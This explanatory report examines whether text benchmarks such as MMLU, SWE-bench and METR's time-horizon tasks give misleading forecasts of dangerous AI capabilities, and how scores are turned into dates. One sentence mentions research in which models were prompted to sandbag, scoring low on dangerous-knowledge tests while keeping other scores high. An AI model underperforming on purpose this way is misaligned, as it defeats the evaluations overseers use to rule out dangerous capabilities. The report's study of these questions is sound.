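# Do text-based AI benchmarks give misleading forecasts of dangerous capabilities?

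## What is being forecast, and why text tests are used

AI capability forecasting means predicting when artificial intelligence systems will be able to do particular things. In AI safety, the most important forecasts concern dangerous capabilities, which are skills that would let an AI system, or a person using it, cause severe harm, for example by breaking into well-protected computer networks or producing a biological weapon. Because forecasters cannot observe a skill that does not exist yet, they commonly estimate when it will arrive by extending the trend in successive AI models' scores on standard tests. Most of these tests consist of written questions or programming problems, while much of the feared harm would involve working towards a goal for weeks, handling materials or changing people's minds. The estimated dates may therefore be too early or too late, and it is not obvious which.

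Researchers call these tests benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks are usually inputs paired with desired outputs, and the scoring rule is usually a metric that reduces a model's performance to a single number (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). In a text-centric benchmark, the questions and answers are text or code, and a program can check the answers by comparing them with a key or by running them.

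MMLU is the classic exam-style benchmark. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many of them practice questions for real exams. One high school mathematics question uses three invented units. If four daps equal seven yaps, and five yaps equal three baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30, and the correct answer is C, 40. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the scoring program takes the likeliest letter as the answer. Random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert level at about 90%.

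*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard coding test, contains 2,294 problems drawn from the public records of 12 software projects. In one, a user had reported that Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model gets the report and some of the code, and writes a patch, which is a list of lines to change. A program applies the patch and runs the project's own tests, at least one of which the original code fails. In the attempt the paper describes, the model found the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on. The patch failed a test with the setting off, so no human had to read it to find the mistake. The best model in the original trial, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Developers now usually give such problems to agents, which are models with tools and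 permission to take many steps towards a goal, in this case by opening files, running code and trying again.

Benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Forecasters then have to move to a harder benchmark.

### Why forecasters rely on them

Text benchmarks were designed from the start to be easy to score. Hendrycks and colleagues considered testing free writing but chose multiple choice because written answers are notoriously hard to grade and have no standard metric. Jimenez and colleagues wrote that a useful task must be hard for current models but easy to verify. Coding problems meet both conditions, since running tests can verify the solutions. Eriksson and colleagues note that such benchmarks are also cheap and quick enough for developers to run repeatedly during training.

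Some text tests also have long records. Measuring a trend requires scoring many models on one unchanging test, and MMLU has had the same questions since 2020. Such records are rarer than the number of benchmarks suggests. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases from 2025. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, so most can't be used to compare companies. Of the fifteen most popular, ten include mathematics and three test coding. All twelve benchmarks that they class as strategic planning came out in 2025, so there was no earlier trend to extend. Forecasters who want five years of scores are therefore mostly limited to exams and code.

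Two summary measures build on this material. The time horizon expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete, and the capability index merges many benchmarks into one number. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants to use a simpler text measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It would be used alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a safety threshold.

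### What the tests leave out

The rest of this report uses three skills as test cases because each matters for severe harm and is hard to capture in a question with a checkable answer.

Carrying out a long plan means pursuing a goal over days or weeks, noticing when a step has failed and recovering from it. On MMLU, a model only has to pick one of four answers to each question. Coding problems come closer to testing long plans, but the human solutions in SWE-bench, a collection by Jimenez and colleagues, change an average of 33 lines in fewer than two files.

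Acting in the physical world is even further from what text tests measure. A model can give the right temperature for a reaction without being able to handle a flask or guide a novice who is handling one. For persuasion, a benchmark can test whether a model identifies the stronger argument, but only experiments with people can show whether anyone changed their mind. Those experiments are slow, and their results vary with the participants.

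Listwan (2025), in *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, points out that companies also have good reason to report mathematics and programming scores, which help sell products, but may hesitate to advertise how well a model deceives. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Eriksson and colleagues quote, criticize the tests themselves, arguing that professional exams "overemphasize precisely the thing that language models are good at". If so, exam scores overstate professional skill, and forecast dates based on them are too early.

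In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this omission. They used the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, which lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies for developers to examine when they assess the most serious risks. They checked 194,955 questions against this list, drawn from six benchmarks: MMLU; Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks; CommonsenseQA; TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods; BBQ, a test of social bias; and Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions by subject experts. Researchers labelled 597 of the questions by hand and compared three AI models' labels with their own. The model that agreed best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the full set. It assigned very few questions to the capabilities relevant here.

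| Capability in the EU code | Questions | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | 851 | Big Bench Hard (574), Humanity's Last Exam (217) |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | Big Bench Hard (300), MMLU (245) |
| Control of physical systems | 277 | BBQ (245) |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | MMLU (29) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 | MMLU (16) |
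| Autonomy | 5 | MMLU (4) |
| Automated AI research | 0 | none |

Even these numbers are probably too high. Nearly all the questions under physical control come from BBQ, a set of written questions about stereotypes, and it is hard to see how any of them could test the control of a machine. About a fifth of the capability labels the judge assigned on the hand-labelled sample were also wrong. A count of 5 or 17 therefore shows only that there were almost no such questions.

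The total also needs correcting, because the audit counts 115,700 questions for MMLU, seven times the size of the actual exam. This is probably because it includes the 99,842 auxiliary training questions that TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test* page lists as part of the download. If so, about half the corpus is questions that don't count toward a model's score. The finding holds even without MMLU, since planning still makes up only about 1% of the remaining questions, persuasion 0.5% and physical control 0.3%.

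The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limit. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests because they saw little direct safety relevance in them, although coding tests are the text tests closest to hacking, AI research and long tasks. They also counted only benchmarks, almost all of them ones that companies cite in public. Developers run separate tests for dangerous capabilities, some of them confidentially with outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo. Some of the danger tests are themselves text tests, such as an exam in practical virology. The audit therefore describes the public record that an outside forecaster has to work from, but is poor evidence of what the companies know.

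### What depends on the date

Dates matter because the leading developers have tied their precautions to capability thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold in a dangerous skill until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic adopted a similar if-then policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks like these have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Safeguards take months to build, so companies can use forecasts to decide when to start building them.

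Some skills have no threshold. OpenAI removed manipulation from its framework in April 2025, so a forecast about persuasion has no fixed trigger at that company. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would handle the risk through terms of service that restrict use in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations after release.

If a forecast comes too late, the safeguards will not be ready. Something close to this happened to OpenAI in August 2026, when it had early evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, a hold on its largest planned training run, and a significant number of other jobs that had to wait until they met new security rules, all at "great cost". A security incident in the same weeks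 was part of the reason, so the threshold was not responsible for all of the disruption. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation. Preparation had gone more smoothly for biology in June 2025, when, by its own account, OpenAI set out stronger safeguards while its models were still approaching the High threshold.

Forecasts that are too early do less harm than forecasts that are too late, but they still do some. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, which is a lot to use on a danger that is years away. Early forecasts can also damage credibility. Anthropic (2026) had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed, and it concedes that this uncertainty weakened its public case. The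 problem there was unclear thresholds rather than a failed prediction, but a predicted danger that does not appear on time would presumably do at least as much damage. Because a late warning can lead to irreversible harm, it makes sense to prepare before the predicted date, but that is not a reason to make the prediction itself earlier.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Companies have mostly used text tests to show that a model is not dangerous. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with ordinary safeguards if its capabilities were far enough from the policy's thresholds. The reasoning is that making a biological weapon requires a good deal of biological knowledge, so a model that fails an exam on that knowledge cannot be much help. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because making a weapon also has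 requirements that the exam doesn't test.

Tests can rule out a dangerous capability only while models fail them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models pass most of the quick, easy tests it can run in biology. These results are no longer strong evidence that the risk is low, but they are not enough to show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. A similar problem is emerging with automated AI research. Anthropic judged in the same month that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold there, but said that this was getting harder to rule out confidently and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Using a low score to rule out a capability also assumes that the model tried to do well. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment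 in which researchers prompted leading models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping up their scores on other tests.

If an exam measures something a danger requires, the date when models pass it is the earliest the danger could arrive. A forecaster who uses a trend in text scores to predict that date, and treats it as the arrival date, will be too early. But if the danger doesn't require what the exam measures, it could arrive before models pass. For example, a model might be able to persuade people long before it can pass a physics exam, so a forecaster waiting for the physics score would be too late.

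A forecaster takes a trend in text scores, extends it to some level, and assumes that a model at that level will have a certain risk-relevant skill. The forecast is too early if the predicted date falls before models actually acquire the skill, too late if it falls after, and about right if the gap is short compared with the time it takes to build safeguards. It can go wrong because the trend bends, or because the score stops tracking the skill. For long plans, physical action and persuasion, we need to establish whether forecasts are too early or too late, and whether the error has the same direction for all three. Forecasters could correct for the error with a single adjustment if it does, but not if the direction differs from skill to skill.

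## How benchmark scores are turned into dates

Forecasters turn benchmark scores into a date in six steps. They choose tasks, score models on them, convert the scores to a common scale, fit a trend, set a threshold on the scale and read off when the trend will cross it. Every step rests on assumptions, some of which can shift the date by weeks and others by decades.

The scale is usually either the time horizon from METR, a research nonprofit, or the capability index from Epoch AI, a research group.

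### Choosing tasks and scoring models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures the time horizon with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty. METR has since expanded the collection to 228 tasks.

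The researchers timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated the lengths. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, working as an agent, and METR converted every result into a success or a failure.

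Anyone who forecasts danger from these results assumes that the tasks resemble the work that would make a model dangerous. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those in a changing environment, but improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks.

Task lengths also depend on whom the researchers time. On a small set of tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A "two-hour task" therefore means two hours for a capable newcomer. If a danger requires the skill of an experienced insider, a forecast based on newcomers' times will be too early.

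Epoch AI's index doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,324 existing scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI had run some of the tests under consistent conditions. The other scores came from outside sources, which often gave different models different tools on the same benchmark, so part of the difference between two models' scores may come from how they were tested.

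### The two scales

For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve that relates success to task length:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes on the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and equals one half when x is zero. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so the predicted chance of success is 50%.

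If a model has a horizon of 100 minutes and β is 0.6 with base-2 logarithms, its predicted chance of success is 80% on a 20-minute task and 20% on a 500-minute task. This slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. A thousand one-hour problems also don't count as a thousand-hour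 task, because a thousand people could each do one.

The formula works only if the time a person needs for a task is a good guide to how hard it is for a model, and if success rates follow this curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, treats the logistic curve as a convenient description, not as an account of how models fail. Its fitted horizons depend on the human baseline, the family of tasks and the mix of attempts available for each model.

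Ho and colleagues use a similar formula for the capability index, but they estimate difficulty from the models' scores:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The predicted score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 when capability equals difficulty. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores about 0.73, and one a unit below scores about 0.27. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all 1,324 scores. Two models can then appear on the same scale without having been tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link their benchmarks, for example by having been tested on both.

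The predictions depend only on the difference between C and D, so the scale has no natural zero. Its unit is also arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Epoch AI has since changed the units, and GPT-5's capability is now 150 (Lewis 2026, *General capability*).

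Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't literally capture a model's abilities and that they chose one for simplicity. The index works fairly well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the fitted values explain 81% of the variation. But Claude models do better than predicted on coding and worse on GeoBench, which requires more than text. Similarly, if a model were unusually persuasive for its general ability, the index wouldn't reflect that unless the benchmarks tested persuasion.

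### Fitting a trend and setting a threshold

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon doubles in a fixed amount of calendar time, called the doubling time. The doubling time was 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days) across models from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3 in 2025, which had a horizon of 110 minutes.

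The forecast date depends on the period used to fit the trend. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. A horizon 100 times the present one would take about 29 months to reach at the 2025 rate and about 46 at the long-run rate. The fit doesn't show whether a recent speed-up will last, so forecasters have to judge that themselves.

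Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes making this choice in January 2026. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up.

Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at one month of human work, which they count as 167 hours, and their trend reaches it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. According to the essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR has suggested that a horizon of tens of hours might be enough to automate much of AI research, and that a month might be enough to cause catastrophic harm to society. Neither figure comes from the data. The essay also questions whether the time horizon is a sound concept at all, since a longer horizon doesn't easily explain what made Isaac Newton unusually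 productive. Lewis makes the related criticism that, however carefully a forecaster extends the trend, the claim that a given value means danger rests entirely on the threshold.

Even with the same threshold, the two scales give different dates. Ho and colleagues found that capability closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, and they convert between the two using horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is capability and the horizon is in minutes. A horizon of 167 hours corresponds to a capability of about 3.7. The leading models' capability was rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, the trend reaches 3.7 around August 2027, or in spring 2027 at the fast end of the interval and early 2028 at the slow end. That is before the earliest date Kwa and colleagues gave, mainly because Epoch AI's rate implies that the horizon doubles about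 every four months instead of every seven.

### A worked example

Once a forecaster has chosen a threshold and a doubling time, one line of arithmetic gives the date:

time to threshold = doubling time × log2(target horizon / present horizon)

The number of doublings remaining is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the present horizon. Suppose the present horizon is 100 minutes, the target is 167 hours (10,020 minutes) and the doubling time is four months. The target is about 100 times the present horizon, so reaching it takes 6.6 doublings, or 27 months.

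A dangerous skill that the test doesn't measure directly may differ from the tested skill in two ways. A level gap is a difference in how advanced a model is at the two skills on the same date. A rate gap is a difference in how fast the two skills improve. The table shows what happens if the dangerous skill starts 50 times lower, if it doubles every 20 months instead of every four, and if both are true.

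| Case | Present horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested skill | 100 minutes | 4 months | 6.6 | 27 months |
| Level gap only | 2 minutes | 4 months | 12.3 | 49 months |
| Rate gap only | 100 minutes | 20 months | 6.6 | 133 months |
| Level gap and rate gap | 2 minutes | 20 months | 12.3 | 246 months |

The inputs are figures METR published in July 2025. The last case combines a starting level from one domain with a doubling time from another, so it illustrates the arithmetic, not a real skill. The leading models' horizons on software tasks have since risen far above 100 minutes, so the 27 months is not a current forecast.

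A rate gap distorts a forecast far more than a level gap. Starting 50 times lower adds only 5.6 doublings, which take less than two years at the fast rate. Doubling five times more slowly makes the whole wait five times longer, and with both gaps the wait is more than 20 years. A forecaster who overlooked both gaps would predict the danger 18 years too early. If a skill is instead ahead of the text scores or improves faster than they do, overlooking the difference makes the forecast too late.

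This is also why forecasters can tolerate crude measurements of the present level. If the measured horizon is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the fast rate. If a danger requires a month of work by an insider who is 5 to 18 times as fast as the contractors who were timed, the date is 9 to 17 months later. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds another 8 to 10 months.

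### How well METR's measurements hold up

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the time a task takes a person measures how difficult it is for a model. They took METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and estimated each task's difficulty mainly from which models solved it. METR's formula requires difficulty to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve, they found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30.

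Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The bent line also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's straight line did on all twelve measures the two statisticians tried.

The correction matters little for present forecasts. It mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while the straight and bent lines nearly coincide for the strongest models. Another flat or steep stretch at longer task lengths could matter. METR's tasks end at about 30 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so a forecast of a 167-hour horizon assumes that difficulty keeps rising at the same pace over lengths that nobody has tested. If difficulty rises more slowly there, models will reach that horizon earlier than forecast, and if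 it rises faster, they will reach it later.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that in 83% of model-task pairs, all of the model's attempts at the task had the same result. METR's formula would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. Running a model eight times on one task therefore provides less information than running it once on each of eight different tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. METR treats each task's length as exactly known and leaves out failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor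 of about 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time is steadier because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. In the worked example, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about five months, and a 10% error in the doubling time shifts it by less than three months. These errors are modest compared with the months or years it takes to build safeguards, and they don't clearly bias the date towards early or late.

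The slope would change if the error grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data cannot rule this out. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for an average professional, and the models would be improving faster than the trend shows.

METR's own checks gave similar results. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which moves the forecast date in the worked example by little more than a month. When METR (2026) compared its enlarged set of tasks with the old one, the long-run doubling time was 196 days with both. This match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 without retesting them, and the two sets share 155 tasks,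 according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

Estimates of horizons at higher reliability are less trustworthy. METR derives the 80% horizon from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. METR (2026) acknowledges that this curve can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. This is a problem for forecasting dangers that require reliable performance, such as a long attack in which one mistake would expose the attacker.

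The shape of the trend is a bigger source of doubt than any of these measurements. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to METR's data, which matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR prefers an exponential curve because it fits the 2019–2025 record much better than a straight line in hours or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejects a curve that eventually levels off, arguing that growth has shown no sign of slowing and that the early part of such a curve looks exponential anyway. That is a good reason not to estimate where a ceiling might be, but it is not evidence that growth has no ceiling.

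### Whether scores can measure speed

Lewis's more basic objection is that test scores can rank models but can't show how fast they are improving. Someone who gets six out of ten in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. To measure speed, a scale needs equal steps, just as one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. Lewis argues that neither the index nor the time horizon has equal steps.

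The logistic function determines the size of the steps in the index. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and one from 50% to 88% counts as two. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and by Lewis's account it fitted the scores just as well. The data therefore do not determine which steps are equal. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the broad shape of the trend is the same with either function.

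The choice of benchmarks worries Lewis more. Developers design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the tests change as the models do. Both scales show progress speeding up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived along with many new reasoning tests that suited them. Both scales may therefore share a distortion, in which case their agreement doesn't confirm the speedup. Lewis presents this as a possibility that fits the data and calls the analysis far from conclusive.

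Time horizons have a real unit, hours of human work, but Lewis doubts that those hours are proportional to ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and two and a half months later Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If hours measured ability directly, that gain of about seven hours would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

Researchers who use latent-ability models have a reply. A latent ability is an unobserved quantity that explains the pattern of successes across many tasks. In Nguyen and Fithian's version, a one-unit rise in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, so equal steps have a definite meaning. After rescaling, their ability estimates almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). *BRIDGE* (2026) reports that task difficulty,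 estimated from models' results, also closely followed the logarithm of the time humans take, with an R² of 0.81. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose in an almost straight line over time, even though their fit used no information about dates.

These results are good evidence that the logarithm of the horizon is a sensible scale for METR's tasks. They are less independent than they look, because Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data and *BRIDGE* relied on METR's tasks and times. They also answer only part of the objection, because steps that are equal in the odds of passing test tasks need not be equal in the ability to cause harm.

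A scale used to forecast a date needs to be one on which progress has been regular, but its steps don't need to represent equal amounts of "true" capability. Relabelling a scale doesn't change the date on which a given curve crosses a given line, but it does change which curve looks straight, and forecasters usually extend the straight one. For example, a straight line through the two Opus models' horizons reaches 167 hours in about eight months on a logarithmic scale, but takes about four and a half years on a scale of plain hours. Two points are too few for a forecast, especially when the 95% interval for the second runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but they show how much the choice of scale can change the date. The long record since 2019 clearly favours the logarithmic scale.

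Claims about speed are more vulnerable to uneven units on a capability index. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises it as finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's progress on Epoch AI's index had about doubled in speed. "Twice as fast" is meaningful only if a one-unit gain represents the same improvement at the top of the index as it does lower down. Outsiders can't easily check the conclusion in other ways, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

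For skills outside software, forecasters may not have a suitable scale. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that in robotics, the time a person needs may not be the best measure of a task's difficulty. Folding a shirt takes a person seconds but has been hard for robots for decades. A forecaster who ranked physical tasks by human time could therefore get a smooth curve and a precise date that were almost unrelated to what robots would be able to do.

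## What the histories of saturated benchmarks show

Both the time horizon and the capability index rely on tests that eventually become too easy to distinguish new models. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a forecaster who wants a longer record has to combine results from several tests.

The table gives leading models' scores on five text benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer with a web search. FrontierMath consists of math problems that typically take a specialist several hours. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench problems chosen after engineers tried to screen out faulty ones.

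| Benchmark | Released | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 43.9% (2020), 86.4% (2023), 88.7% (2024), 90.2% (2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | about 39% (2023), 94% (June 2026) |
| FrontierMath | 2024 | about 2% (late 2024), 40% (end of 2025), 94% (September 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | 74.9% (August 2025), 80.9% (February 2026), 95.5% (June 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 8.3% (early 2025), 48.4% (February 2026), 59.0%, or 64.5% with tools (June 2026) |

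Lee (2026) traces the MMLU scores in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and notes that companies have stopped publishing them. The later FrontierMath scores come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and the first two Humanity's Last Exam scores come from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The June 2026 scores are Anthropic's own figures for its Claude models, as collected by R&D World (2026), Agentpedia, and Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated.

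These histories are good evidence of how quickly developers can get models to master a text skill once a test for it exists. Scores on FrontierMath, for example, rose from almost zero to 94% in under two years. None of the five tests measures planning, physical skill or persuasion, so their histories are not evidence of whether those abilities improved over the same period.

Famous benchmarks may also exaggerate the speed. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated, so about half still separated the leading models. Their index compares the best model with the fifth best:

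saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / expected error in the difference

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows. A benchmark counts as highly saturated when its index is 0.7 or above, which means the gap is smaller than about 0.6 times the expected error.

The count of 29 depends on how the researchers estimated that error. To stop a few huge tests from dominating, they treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. A 500-question test then counts as about 22 questions, and with scores near 90% it is rated highly saturated if the first and fifth models are within about five points of each other. If all 500 questions counted, the models would have to be within about one point. The ranking of benchmarks is nearly the same under both methods, but only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same category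 out of five. The index also doesn't require high scores, so a benchmark where the top five models all score about 30% would qualify.

### Flat curves near the ceiling

Once models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, their scores level off even if the models are still improving. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025, the MMLU score rose by less than four points. Over the same two years, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the leading models' 50% horizon, the length of task they complete about half the time, measured by how long it takes a human expert, rose from about 3.5 minutes to about two hours. A forecaster who relied on MMLU would have concluded that progress had almost stopped and predicted dates for dangerous capabilities that were too late.

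A benchmark's true ceiling is often below 100%. Lee puts MMLU's at about 93%, because roughly 6.5% of its questions contain errors. This matters for any scale that uses a logistic curve running up to 100%, as Ho and colleagues' capability index does, because such a curve measures progress by the change in the odds of a right answer. The rise from 86.4% to 90.2% on MMLU multiplies those odds by about 1.4 if the ceiling is 100%, but by about 2.2 if it is 93.5%. Ignoring the faulty questions therefore makes late progress look slower than it was, which again pushes forecast dates too late.

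Faulty questions and differences in how companies run the test are more likely than random noise to explain the remaining gaps between leading models' MMLU scores. Lee suggests that noise could explain them, but MMLU has so many questions that chance moves a score of 90% by only about a quarter of a point.

Strong models can now find the errors. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models through 5,406 of the questions. The models disputed 69 answers in the key, and 63 of those were wrong. That is about 1% of the questions tested, well under Lee's 6.5%, but the method can't catch an error that the models don't dispute.

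Errors distorted FrontierMath much more. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5 in 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed that at most 10% had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version came out in June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI repaired 135 problems and removed 12.

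The 40% score from the end of 2025 predates this correction, and the 94% score follows it. If a third of the old problems had answer keys that no correct solution could match, a perfect model could have scored only about 67%, and 40% was about 60% of that maximum. Part of the rise to 94% would then come from fixing the test. The models clearly improved a great deal too, but a trend line through the two published scores overstates how quickly.

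A score close to the ceiling can also hide failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to get every retry and every closely related variant right, the average fell to 85.8%. The researchers chose the tasks partly because a failure would be surprising, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary simple tasks.

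Even small failure rates matter for long plans. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step plan only about 54% of the time. A forecaster who treats 97% as mastery will therefore predict too early a date for dangers that need many correct steps in a row.

### Tests built from questions that models fail

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually replace it with questions that current models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, excluded candidate questions that leading models answered correctly. Choosing questions this way keeps a test useful for longer, but it makes the next models' gains look larger than they are.

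Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting each of 1,000 candidate questions right, and the designers keep the 700 or so that it gets wrong. The model's initial score on the new test is therefore zero. If it takes the test again, it will score about 30% without having improved.

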